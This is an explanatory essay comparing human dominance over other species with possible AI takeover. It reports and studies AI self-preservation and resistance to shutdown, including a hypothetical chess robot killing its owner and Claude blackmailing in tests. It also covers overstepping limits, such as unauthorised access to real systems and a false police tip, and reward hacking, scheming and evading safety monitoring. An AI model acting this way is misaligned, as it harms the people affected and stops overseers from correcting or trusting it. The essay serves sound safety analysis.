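The figure for wild animals is disputed. Santini and colleagues used local population densities instead and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that about 85% of this weight came from ten species, and that the method gives far higher populations than most experts accept. Even 55 million tonnes would be only about a twentieth of the weight of people and livestock.

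The total weight of large land mammals, including people and livestock, has apparently risen about four and a half times since before the great extinctions, from 0.04 to 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon, according to a widely cited comparison. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the pre-extinction figure is very uncertain, and that media reports have largely ignored this. If wild herds were once bigger than the estimate assumes, the rise was smaller and the loss of wild animals greater. Livestock production now takes up more than a quarter of the Earth's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*.

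Figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization imply that people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every person alive. About 75 billion are chickens. The rest include billions of ducks, about 1.5 billion pigs and about 300 million cattle. These figures exclude fish and the several billion male chicks that egg producers kill soon after hatching because they will never lay eggs. Researchers estimate from reported catch weights that people catch between one and two trillion wild fish a year, many of them small fish used to make fishmeal and oil.

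About 27 billion chickens are alive at any moment. Dividing that by the 75 billion slaughtered each year gives an average life of a little over four months. Most birds bred for meat live about six weeks, but laying hens live longer and raise the average. A chicken can live for five years or more.

Some animals have fared better among people. The world has hundreds of millions of dogs and perhaps a quarter of a million wolves. Cats have also done well, as have rats and pigeons, though people mostly do not want rats or pigeons around. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, but around one and a half billion cattle are alive.

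### Killing, use and side effects

People have rarely set out to destroy a whole species. One of the clearer cases is the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that farmers in Tasmania blamed for killing sheep. Between 1888 and 1909, the government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Even in this case, most bounty collectors probably wanted the money and fewer dead sheep, rather than to wipe out the species.

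Mammoth hunters wanted meat, hides and bone, and they would have been better off if the mammoths had survived. If Svenning and colleagues are right, hunting for food and materials caused most of the losses among the largest land animals, but the extinctions were a side effect.

Introduced species seem to have been the leading cause of the extinctions recorded since 1500. Sailors brought pigs and goats for food and rats by accident, and nobody planned for the rats to eat the eggs of ground-nesting birds. On the continents, the main cause was habitat loss, which is now the main threat overall. Farmers clear forests because they want the land, and whatever lived there has to move or die.

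Farming has probably caused the most suffering. This depends on what chickens and fish can feel, which scientists still debate, and on how much wild animals suffer when they lose their habitat, which nobody has measured. But humans farm so many animals that, on most reasonable guesses, farming has caused more suffering than hunting or habitat loss. Fishing is the only other obvious candidate.

Extinction and suffering therefore have mostly different causes. Farming keeps a species going, because a farmer needs chickens next year too. It also requires the stronger party to have a use for the weaker one. A machine that doesn't need human labour might have no use for people, but it could still harm them as a side effect of what it does.

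### Species that people have saved

People have also prevented extinctions. Bolam and colleagues (2021) asked experts how likely various threatened species would have been to die out without help. They concluded that conservation had saved 28 to 48 species of birds and mammals since 1993, and that without it three to four times as many would have died out as did. These figures rest on expert judgement, but some cases are hard to doubt. Przewalski's horse survived only in captivity until people returned it to the wild in Mongolia.

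Langhammer and colleagues (2024) pooled 186 studies and found that conservation improved the state of wildlife or slowed its decline in about two-thirds of cases. Some of the best results are in Europe, where people have become more tolerant of large animals. Svenning and colleagues report that beaver and European bison numbers there have each grown more than 160-fold since the early 1960s, and wolf numbers about 19-fold.

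Gorillas are especially relevant because the comparison with AI so often uses them. Mountain gorillas have increased from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world’s last remaining population* gives a total of 1,063, with 604 in the Virunga mountains and 459 in and around Bwindi. CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018) gives a low of 242 in 1981, but that figure seems to cover only the Virungas. A new count at Bwindi was under way in 2025, and IGCP (2025), a gorilla conservation programme, expected the results in 2026.

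Grauer's gorillas, which belong to the same species as mountain gorillas and live in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, have declined by about 60% in some twenty years, to fewer than 7,000. If those figures are roughly right, their population has fallen by about 10,000, more than twenty times the increase in mountain gorillas since the 1980s. They face mining, spreading farms and insecurity, and conservation groups can't work safely in much of their range. Their numbers have held steady in a few protected areas, including some that local communities manage.

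People who care about gorillas can save them, but other people want minerals or farmland, or are fighting a war. Senckenberg says the mountain gorillas' recovery could quickly reverse if protection stopped.

### What the record implies about the odds

If humans are to a superintelligence as other species are to humans, one could treat the share of species that died out as the chance that humans will die out. The table does this for four reference classes, and its last column applies Laplace's rule of succession to the same counts.

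| Reference class | Species | Extinct | Share extinct | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mammals, since 1500 | 6,234 | about 89 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more, last 50,000 years | 57 | 46 | 81% | 80% |
| Other human species, last 100,000 years | at least 4 | all | 100% | 83% |
| Living species of non-human great ape | 7 | 0 | 0% | 11% |

The first row uses Wiens and Saban's figures, in which mammals make up 9% of the 989 extinct species, or about 89. The third row uses Laplace's rule, assuming exactly four other human species.

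The answers range from 0% to 100% depending on the class, and each class seems reasonable on its own. Humans are mammals, and fairly large ones, as well as great apes and a species of human. Someone can therefore frighten people by choosing the Neanderthals or reassure them by choosing mammals since 1500.

The great apes show how much the share of species lost can depend on which species are counted. Counting only the seven living species gives zero by definition. Svenning and colleagues note that southern Asia lost several kinds of orangutan during the late Quaternary. If there were three, including them raises the share to three out of ten, or 30%. The IUCN lists all seven living species as endangered or critically endangered.

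The rows also cover different periods, about 500 years for the first and about 50,000 for the second. If the losses were spread evenly over time, both would come to about 0.3% of the remaining species per century, although one total is nearly sixty times the other. The same rate wouldn't necessarily apply to humans, because the losses came in bursts and their pace depended on how fast people spread and what tools they had. A superintelligence would have different tools and might spread much faster.

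The typical species that has died out since 1500 lived on one island and had never encountered rats. Humans number more than eight billion, live on every continent and can eat almost anything. This ought to make them harder to wipe out, but perhaps not by much. Many of the giant animals that went extinct also had broad diets and could live in several climates. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

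The figures would look very different if they measured disempowerment instead of extinction. All seven nonhuman great ape species and the eleven remaining species of giant plant-eaters now depend on human decisions for their survival. Mountain gorillas, listed as a success in the table, would be a failure by that measure.

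## How a machine could harm humans without hating them

Humans killed mammoths for meat and cleared forests for farmland. A machine doesn't eat, and few people would try to make one greedy or cruel, so an AI would need some other motive to use its advantage over humans as humans used theirs over other species. Many people who fear AI think almost any goal would be a sufficient motive.

They argue that an AI's goal need not include human welfare. The AI will usually find that goal easier to reach if it has more resources and nobody turns it off. People need many of the same resources and might try to turn it off. These transhumanists conclude that the AI would harm people while pursuing its goal, as the dam builder in Hawking's example drowns the ants.

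### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and influential version of this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves, acquire resources and stop anyone from altering their goals. In the text of his conference talk, *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he predicted that even a chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless people designed it very carefully.

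Suppose a robot cares only about winning at chess. If someone unplugs it, it can't win any more games, so it prefers plans that keep it plugged in. If it expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, killing the owner serves its goal even better, though it has nothing against them. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that this happens "because nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder". (A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.)

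Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says his nine-year-old nephew understood the logic and could explain it to friends, while some adults at his lectures stood up and screamed at him. The logic is simple, but it concerns an unusual robot. Today's chess programs play far better than any human, but they do nothing to stop people closing them, because they only search through chess moves and have no information about owners or plugs. Omohundro's robot plans actions in the world outside the game and has only one goal.

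In 2012 Bostrom stated the two general claims behind the example. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If it is true, the young Yudkowsky was wrong to count on a superintelligence to do what is right. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is, and a superintelligence could still be extremely kind.

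Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals because these help them achieve a wide range of final goals. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Philosophers dispute some items on the list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A robot whose goal is to win at chess would seem to have a reason to stop its owner from retraining it to play draughts, since it would then win fewer chess games. But once the robot has given up chess, they argue, it is no longer failing to pursue a goal it has. This matters because an AI that didn't resist retraining would be much easier to correct.

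### Nine goals in ten

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), presented at a leading AI conference in 2021, turned part of this reasoning into a theorem. In a simple example, an AI must decide whether to let people switch it off. Being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets it choose among nine others. Someone who knew nothing about the AI's goal might consider each of the ten outcomes equally likely to be the one it most prefers. There would then be a nine in ten chance that staying on is its best choice, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

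The AI may also have a lot to gain. If each outcome gets a random score between 0 and 1, being off scores 0.5 on average, while the best of the nine others scores 0.9. (The best of *n* random scores averages *n*/(*n* + 1).)

Turner and colleagues define power in a similar way, as how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. The power of a position *s* is

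(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and R(s) is the reward for starting at *s*, which the agent can't affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit when γ is close to 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end such as being off has a power of 1/2, and a position where the agent can choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3.

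The theorem doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. If a goal gives being off the highest score, swapping that score with another outcome's score produces a goal that favours staying on. Every goal that favours shutdown can be paired in this way with one that doesn't, so goals that favour shutdown can't be the majority among all the ways of rearranging the same scores. In the example, ten different scores can be assigned to the ten outcomes in 3,628,800 ways, and being off gets the highest score in 362,880 of them, or a tenth.

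Turner and colleagues proved their results for agents that always choose the best plan in a finite world that they can fully observe. Their result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run. They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so staying alive is best for most goals, including those unrelated to the game's usual score. Real AI systems don't meet these conditions exactly, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over.

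### From staying on to taking over

An AI that wants to stay on could harm people to avoid being switched off, or it could make itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. The theorem doesn't establish which it would do. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others.

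The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this gap is the main problem. The claim that agents will pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would help with many goals, and the claim that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently is much stronger still. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. But the orthogonality thesis implies that it might equally well have no such scruples, so the argument for catastrophe needs evidence about which is more likely.

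Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how the outcomes are divided. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a sealed region where an AI can do harmless things like counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has 91 distinct states and staying awake still leads to nine, then 91 goals in 100 favour Dreamland. By the same reasoning as before, most AIs would go there voluntarily, and the danger would be easy to remove. The figure of nine in ten is therefore not a good estimate of a probability, and anyone who objects that a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much alike is no longer relying on the raw count. The chess robot would still avoid Dreamland, because it can't win any games there.

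Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are random and applies standard decision theory. He finds three biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards choices that leave more choices later. These can conflict when a plan involves seizing power. There are many such plans, because power opens up so many later choices, but they also leave a lot to chance. Gallow admits that "I've no idea which of these biases will win out", and concludes that they give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, but concedes to Gallow that knowing an incentive's direction without its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

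Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a partial defence. He proves that an agent with random goals tends to prefer a position from which it could bring about a wider range of results, for some ways of making "wider" precise. This covers survival fairly well, since an agent that is still running can usually do nothing if it wants to, and so loses little by surviving. But many positions can't be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two kinds of control:

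- It can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, and the other nine then share the rest equally.

Which option gives an agent more useful power depends on what the agent wants. If it is happy with every outcome except one, it should rule that one out, which makes a good result certain instead of about 92% likely. If it wants only one outcome, it should raise the chance of that outcome to 25%, because ruling out a different one would give it only an 11% chance.

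This difficulty largely disappears if an agent can get nearly absolute power, which would let it avoid what it hates and obtain what it loves. So Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive for AIs with a good chance of overwhelming power than for AIs in a world of many rivals, where grabbing power is risky and takes a lot of resources. The fourth premise, that AI will act on its advantage, depends partly on the third, that it will have one, because a larger advantage is less risky to use.

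One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each of them has complete power over the pizza, and they lose it only when they want different toppings and stop giving way.

### Goals that come from training

Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random; they try to train it to do what they want. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, the rule that scores an AI's behaviour. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, or could rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of these four options would harm her, but that doesn't make most passers-by dangerous, because their values weren't chosen at random.

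Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, take this objection further. They criticize an argument by AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith observed that a great many goals could lead an AI to scheme, whereas an AI that does well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Other things being equal, training should therefore be more likely to produce a schemer.

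Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of possible rules that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these rules give wrong answers to most other sums. Such networks learn to add, although by the counting argument they should memorise their examples and fail at everything else. Networks can also learn bad rules. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and hardly better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoided many such networks and produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time.

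Belrose and Pope conclude that people who count goals misuse the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The results also depend on how one divides the possibilities, as in Dreamland. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less.

One of several commenters said that the safety researcher Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected version of the argument, which gives more weight to the possibilities that training is more likely to find. Training favours simple rules, because many different settings of a network's internal numbers produce the same simple rule. Networks learn to add because addition is far simpler than a random table of wrong answers. But the simplest goal that does well in training may not be the one the developers had in mind.

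Another commenter argued that scheming differs from adding. A network that has memorised its examples fails when given a new sum, but a capable schemer would give good answers whenever it recognised a test, whatever its goal. Good behaviour in training would therefore reveal little about that goal. This is a strong reply if an AI can already plan that way and has a reason to, but it doesn't explain how the AI acquired a hidden goal.

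The commenters also discussed an AI trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. It learned to run to the right rather than to collect the coin. The problem went away when researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels. Training had produced the wrong goal, but this was easy to fix, partly because the researchers knew what the AI might be confusing with the coin. They might not know that when the goal is more complicated.

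Belrose and Pope seem right that a raw count is weak evidence about what training will produce. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, states this kind of argument with the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer result. Training is a reason to expect it, though nobody knows how strong. But putting the chance of scheming at 0.1% is much too confident. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but doesn't by itself make it unlikely. Belrose and Pope offer some separate evidence about what networks tend to learn, but they describe it only briefly.

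### The drive to dominate

Steven Pinker, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have a different objection. They think people who fear AI are attributing a primate's ambitions to a machine. Humans descend from social primates, among whom high rank brought food and mates, so evolution gave many humans a desire to dominate. Intelligence is a separate trait, so a machine that never had to compete for rank could be brilliant and have no wish to be in charge of anyone.

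Most serious writers on the subject don't expect a robot uprising, so this is a better reply to films than to them. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that they dismiss the idea of machines spontaneously hating humans as anthropomorphic and worry about indifference instead. Omohundro's robot, for example, does not seek rank and would leave its owner alone if the owner didn't try to unplug it.

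The objection still has some force. People with an evolved taste for status often pursue it when it does them no good. An AI without that taste would seek power only as far as power helped with something else, and might not seek it at all if it could finish its task this afternoon with the computer it already had. In place of a drive to dominate, the mechanism needs:

- an AI that makes plans about the real world, including the people who could stop it
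- a goal large or long-lasting enough that more time and resources keep helping
- too little concern for people, or too weak a rule against harming them, to outweigh what it would gain
- enough power that working against people looks better than working with them.

None of these follows from intelligence alone. Companies have commercial reasons to build the first two, because an assistant that can run a long project by itself is worth more than one that only answers questions. They have strong reasons to avoid the third, but whether they will succeed is the point people disagree about most. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that the two have no evidence that AIs with alien preferences would kill everyone as a side effect.

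Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has the kind of goal the mechanism requires. They think talk of goals just summarises behaviour, and that a trained network is a collection of habits that different situations bring out. If so, an AI might act like a determined chess player in one setting and a helpful clerk in another, without pursuing one goal across both. This would make a takeover less likely. But an AI that reliably completed long projects would have to behave much as if it had a lasting goal, at least while working on them.

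### What 111 experts knew about it

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in AI, most of them academics. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The abstract reports that 21% had heard of the idea, but this is too low because some of the 63% had heard of it too.

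Many experts accepted something like the conclusion without knowing the term. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Experts who knew less about instrumental convergence tended to worry less. The correlation between knowing the idea and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. This is probably not due to chance in a sample of 111, but it is weak, since the two answers share only about 5% of their variation. Among those familiar with the idea, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

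Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research rather than because they disagree with it. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They know the term from their work, and they probably chose that work because they were worried. The correlation is weak enough that this group could account for much of it. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to.

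The correlation also doesn't show that the worried experts are right. People who know what "rising sign" means are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology.

Field also had each participant read one of four short passages, including one in which Russell explains the alignment problem. None of the passages changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A short passage is a weak test, but Russell's explanation should probably have had more effect if experts were unworried mainly because nobody had explained the argument to them.

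## The objection that people make and train AI

People shape AI in ways that gorillas never shaped humans. They design a system, choose what it should care about, decide what it learns from, and reward the behavior they want. They also test it before release and can retrain or scrap it if it behaves badly.

The fact that people make and train AI may be the largest difference between the two cases. It bears on the fourth premise, that AI will act on its advantage as humans acted on theirs. The objection doesn't require developers to have perfect control, since even clumsy training gives them more influence over AI than gorillas had over humans. Whether that influence is enough depends on how reliably training produces the character that developers want.

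### How a language model learns to behave

A language model starts as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. In pretraining, a computer feeds the network human writing and has it give a probability to every possible next word. The computer then adjusts the numbers slightly, so the word that came next in the text becomes more probable. After trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text plausibly.

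To predict text well, a language model has to learn a lot about people. For example, the next line of a widow's letter is easier to guess if you know what grief is like. Developers don't have to list everything that people care about, as the user of Bostrom's giant calculator would, because the text a present-day model is trained on already covers most of it.

But the same training also prepares the model to continue a murderer's letter. Pretraining produces a model that can play many characters, and developers then try to make it play one consistently. They train it on sample conversations in which an assistant behaves well. They also have it write several answers to the same question. People, or another model trained on people's judgements, pick the best answer, and further training makes answers like it more likely. Developers also train the model on tasks such as repairing software, rewarding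 it when an automatic check finds that the repair works.

These stages can leave gaps. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a gap in the model's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas in the scenarios Claude was acting on its own with tools such as email. The researchers think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the researchers are right, the behavior came partly from human writing, because so much science fiction is about machines that turn on their makers.

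### Foxes, dogs and bulls

People have shaped the temperament of other animals for thousands of years. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes from fur farms, allowing only the tamest to breed. By the tenth generation, 18% of the cubs belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. After about forty years, the figure was 70% to 80%.

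Domestication resembles AI training in that people select animals for behavior they like, without understanding the brains that produce it. It has also worked. Large dogs could kill their sleeping owners, but hardly any do. Developers have some advantages over breeders. A fox breeder waits a year for each generation and must choose among the cubs born, whereas a developer can adjust a model many thousands of times a day and write the examples it learns from.

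The comparison with domestication fails because AI could become far more powerful and cunning than any domesticated animal. Most importantly, domesticated animals remained weaker than the people who bred them, while AI developers may be shaping something that will become stronger than they are. People can deal with a flaw in a dog's temperament when they find one, and although domesticated bulls still kill farmers, people remain in control of the farm. Belyaev's foxes also could not work out that tame cubs were allowed to breed and then pretend to be tame until someone opened the cage, but a capable AI might do the equivalent. Parents do manage to raise children who become stronger than they are, but children, unlike AI, are born with human brains.

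### Evolution and contraception

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured whatever passed on the most genes. It produced humans, who mostly don't care how many copies of their genes exist. People want sex, sweet food and the company of those they love, and once they were clever enough they invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. So rewarding an AI for helpful behaviour need not produce an AI that wants to help. The mismatch in humans was hard to see until technology gave them new options, and a superintelligence would have many new options.

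Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, denies that human evolution is a good guide to AI training. He was answering a related claim, that an AI's abilities will increase suddenly as humanity's did, but the difference he describes between evolution and training matters here too. Natural selection changed genes, which set up a brain with certain likes and dislikes. The brain then learned within one lifetime, and selection did not adjust what it had learned. Most of that learning was lost when the animal died. AI training directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour, at every step.

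This suggests an explanation for contraception that would not apply to AI. Nobody in the Stone Age had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not give people a desire for it, only desires for things that usually went with it. A language model learns the concept of human welfare from text before anyone rewards it for anything. Developers can also imagine the new options an AI might have and test what it does with them.

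These differences are a good reason not to estimate a probability from human evolution, but the example still has some value. Hardly any precedent would be usable if every difference in mechanism ruled it out. Training still rewards what a system does, and a system might do the right thing for several reasons. A model that has learned what human welfare is could come to care about it, or use that knowledge to please whoever scores its behavior.

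The evidence from this example is also mixed. Most people still want children, and the human population has grown from a few million at the end of the last ice age to more than eight billion. But women in more than half of the world's countries now have too few children to replace the population, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect once people have the option. Human evolution therefore shows that a selection process can miss its target, but AI systems themselves are better evidence of how often AI training does.

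### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment and found it in several models. Nature Asia reports that it is still unclear how the effect spreads from one task to another.

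Betley reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that the effect disappeared when the training data gave an innocent reason for the bad code, such as teaching computer security. One plausible explanation is that, without such a reason, the model learned to play the sort of character who would quietly sabotage a customer's software, and that such characters tend to have other unpleasant traits in human writing.

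The effect can be larger. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training one of Meta's Llama models on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty, which lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped to predict which questions it would later answer badly.

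These results are partly encouraging. A modest amount of training changed a model's behavior on many subjects, so good training might spread as widely as bad. But nobody intended the wider change, and a flaw in one part of a model's training could affect behavior that its developers never thought to check.

The researchers used bad examples on purpose, but developers can do something similar by accident. This commonly happens through reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by making software pass a check without repairing it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it deliberately trained a model on 80 real practice environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model escaped its test environment, attacked other computer systems and tried to get round safety monitoring. Before this training, the model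 did not go nearly as far, and neither did several public Claude models.

In April 2026, Anthropic reviewed its regular training environments and flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings. It returned them to training only after fixing them, but says that other flawed environments got past its checks. Accidental flaws like these are therefore common, though developers can find and fix many of them.

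### What Claude did on real computers

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a form it should not have, or worked around limits on data and on its own tools. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one example, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly selected web pages and sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, who learned of it from Anthropic almost twelve weeks later. Anthropic says most of the behaviour was "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. The company considers the real-world impact minimal.

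Tests of hacking ability produced more serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

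Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

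The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Many of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so the search doesn't show that the rate is four in 481 million. The search also relied on a model of the same family, since Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out. The 21% doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use, because hacking tests reward persistence and the model was running without its usual safeguards.

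These incidents look more like Hawking's anthill on a small scale than like a machine trying to rule over people. The model had a job to finish and gave too little weight to other people's property and rules. Soares expects this sort of conduct from indifference, and it occurred in models whose developers were trying to train it out of them. But Claude had a partial excuse that the dam builder lacks, because in the four incidents its testers had told it that nothing was real.

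### Training that worked

Kutasov and colleagues also give some of the best evidence that training can work. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then tried several kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
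|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Good advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the AI in those conversations only advises someone who faces a temptation and never faces one itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

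Anthropic has used these methods in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in tests of this kind. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations similar to the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. The only other released model with that direct training was Haiku 4.5, which later sent the false tip to the police. That incident is consistent with the narrow training being responsible, but one incident can't establish it.

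Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning a superintelligence is an unsolved problem, and that their tests cannot rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic. Anthropic's later case studies found new kinds of failure in simulated work, including altered records and a hidden code change. One of the four hacking incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to the model with the perfect score.

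Training therefore seems to work well on failures that developers know about and can measure, and better than the example of contraception would suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about failures that first appear when an AI is too powerful to correct. The good results on blackmail tests are some evidence about those too, because training on advice to users carried over to situations it never mentioned. But going from advising users to acting in a fictional office is a much smaller change than going from there to controlling the world's power stations.

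### What language models say about animals

Rise for Animals suspects that AI could learn from human writing that it is acceptable for more intelligent beings to use less intelligent ones. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) argues that language models pick up stereotypes and euphemisms about animals from their training text, along with a tendency to deny that animals have minds. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT models rejected speciesist practices only when a prompt encouraged them to, and not always then. OpenAI had trained the models to avoid harmful content about people, but not about animals.

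In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models from six companies 1,003 short statements, such as one praising a pigskin jacket, and asked the models whether each was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They condemned using animals for fur more often than for meat (49% against 28%), much as the Western public does. More capable models were not consistently more critical. Whether 34% is too low depends on your view of using animals for clothing and food, so the result mainly shows that the models had learned mainstream opinion.

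An AI could learn from mainstream opinion that humans matter most, which would make people safer. But it could instead learn that the most capable beings matter most, and a superintelligence might then rank itself above everyone.

Jotautaitė and colleagues ran two experiments on seven models that help tell these lessons apart. In the first, two boats were sinking and the model could save only one. The models nearly always saved one human rather than several dogs or pigs, even 100 of them, and favoured humans more strongly than American adults did. In the second, there was only enough medicine for one patient, a human or a chimpanzee. When the two had equal mental capacities, all seven models were indifferent. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacity, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two were indifferent. American participants consistently favoured the human.

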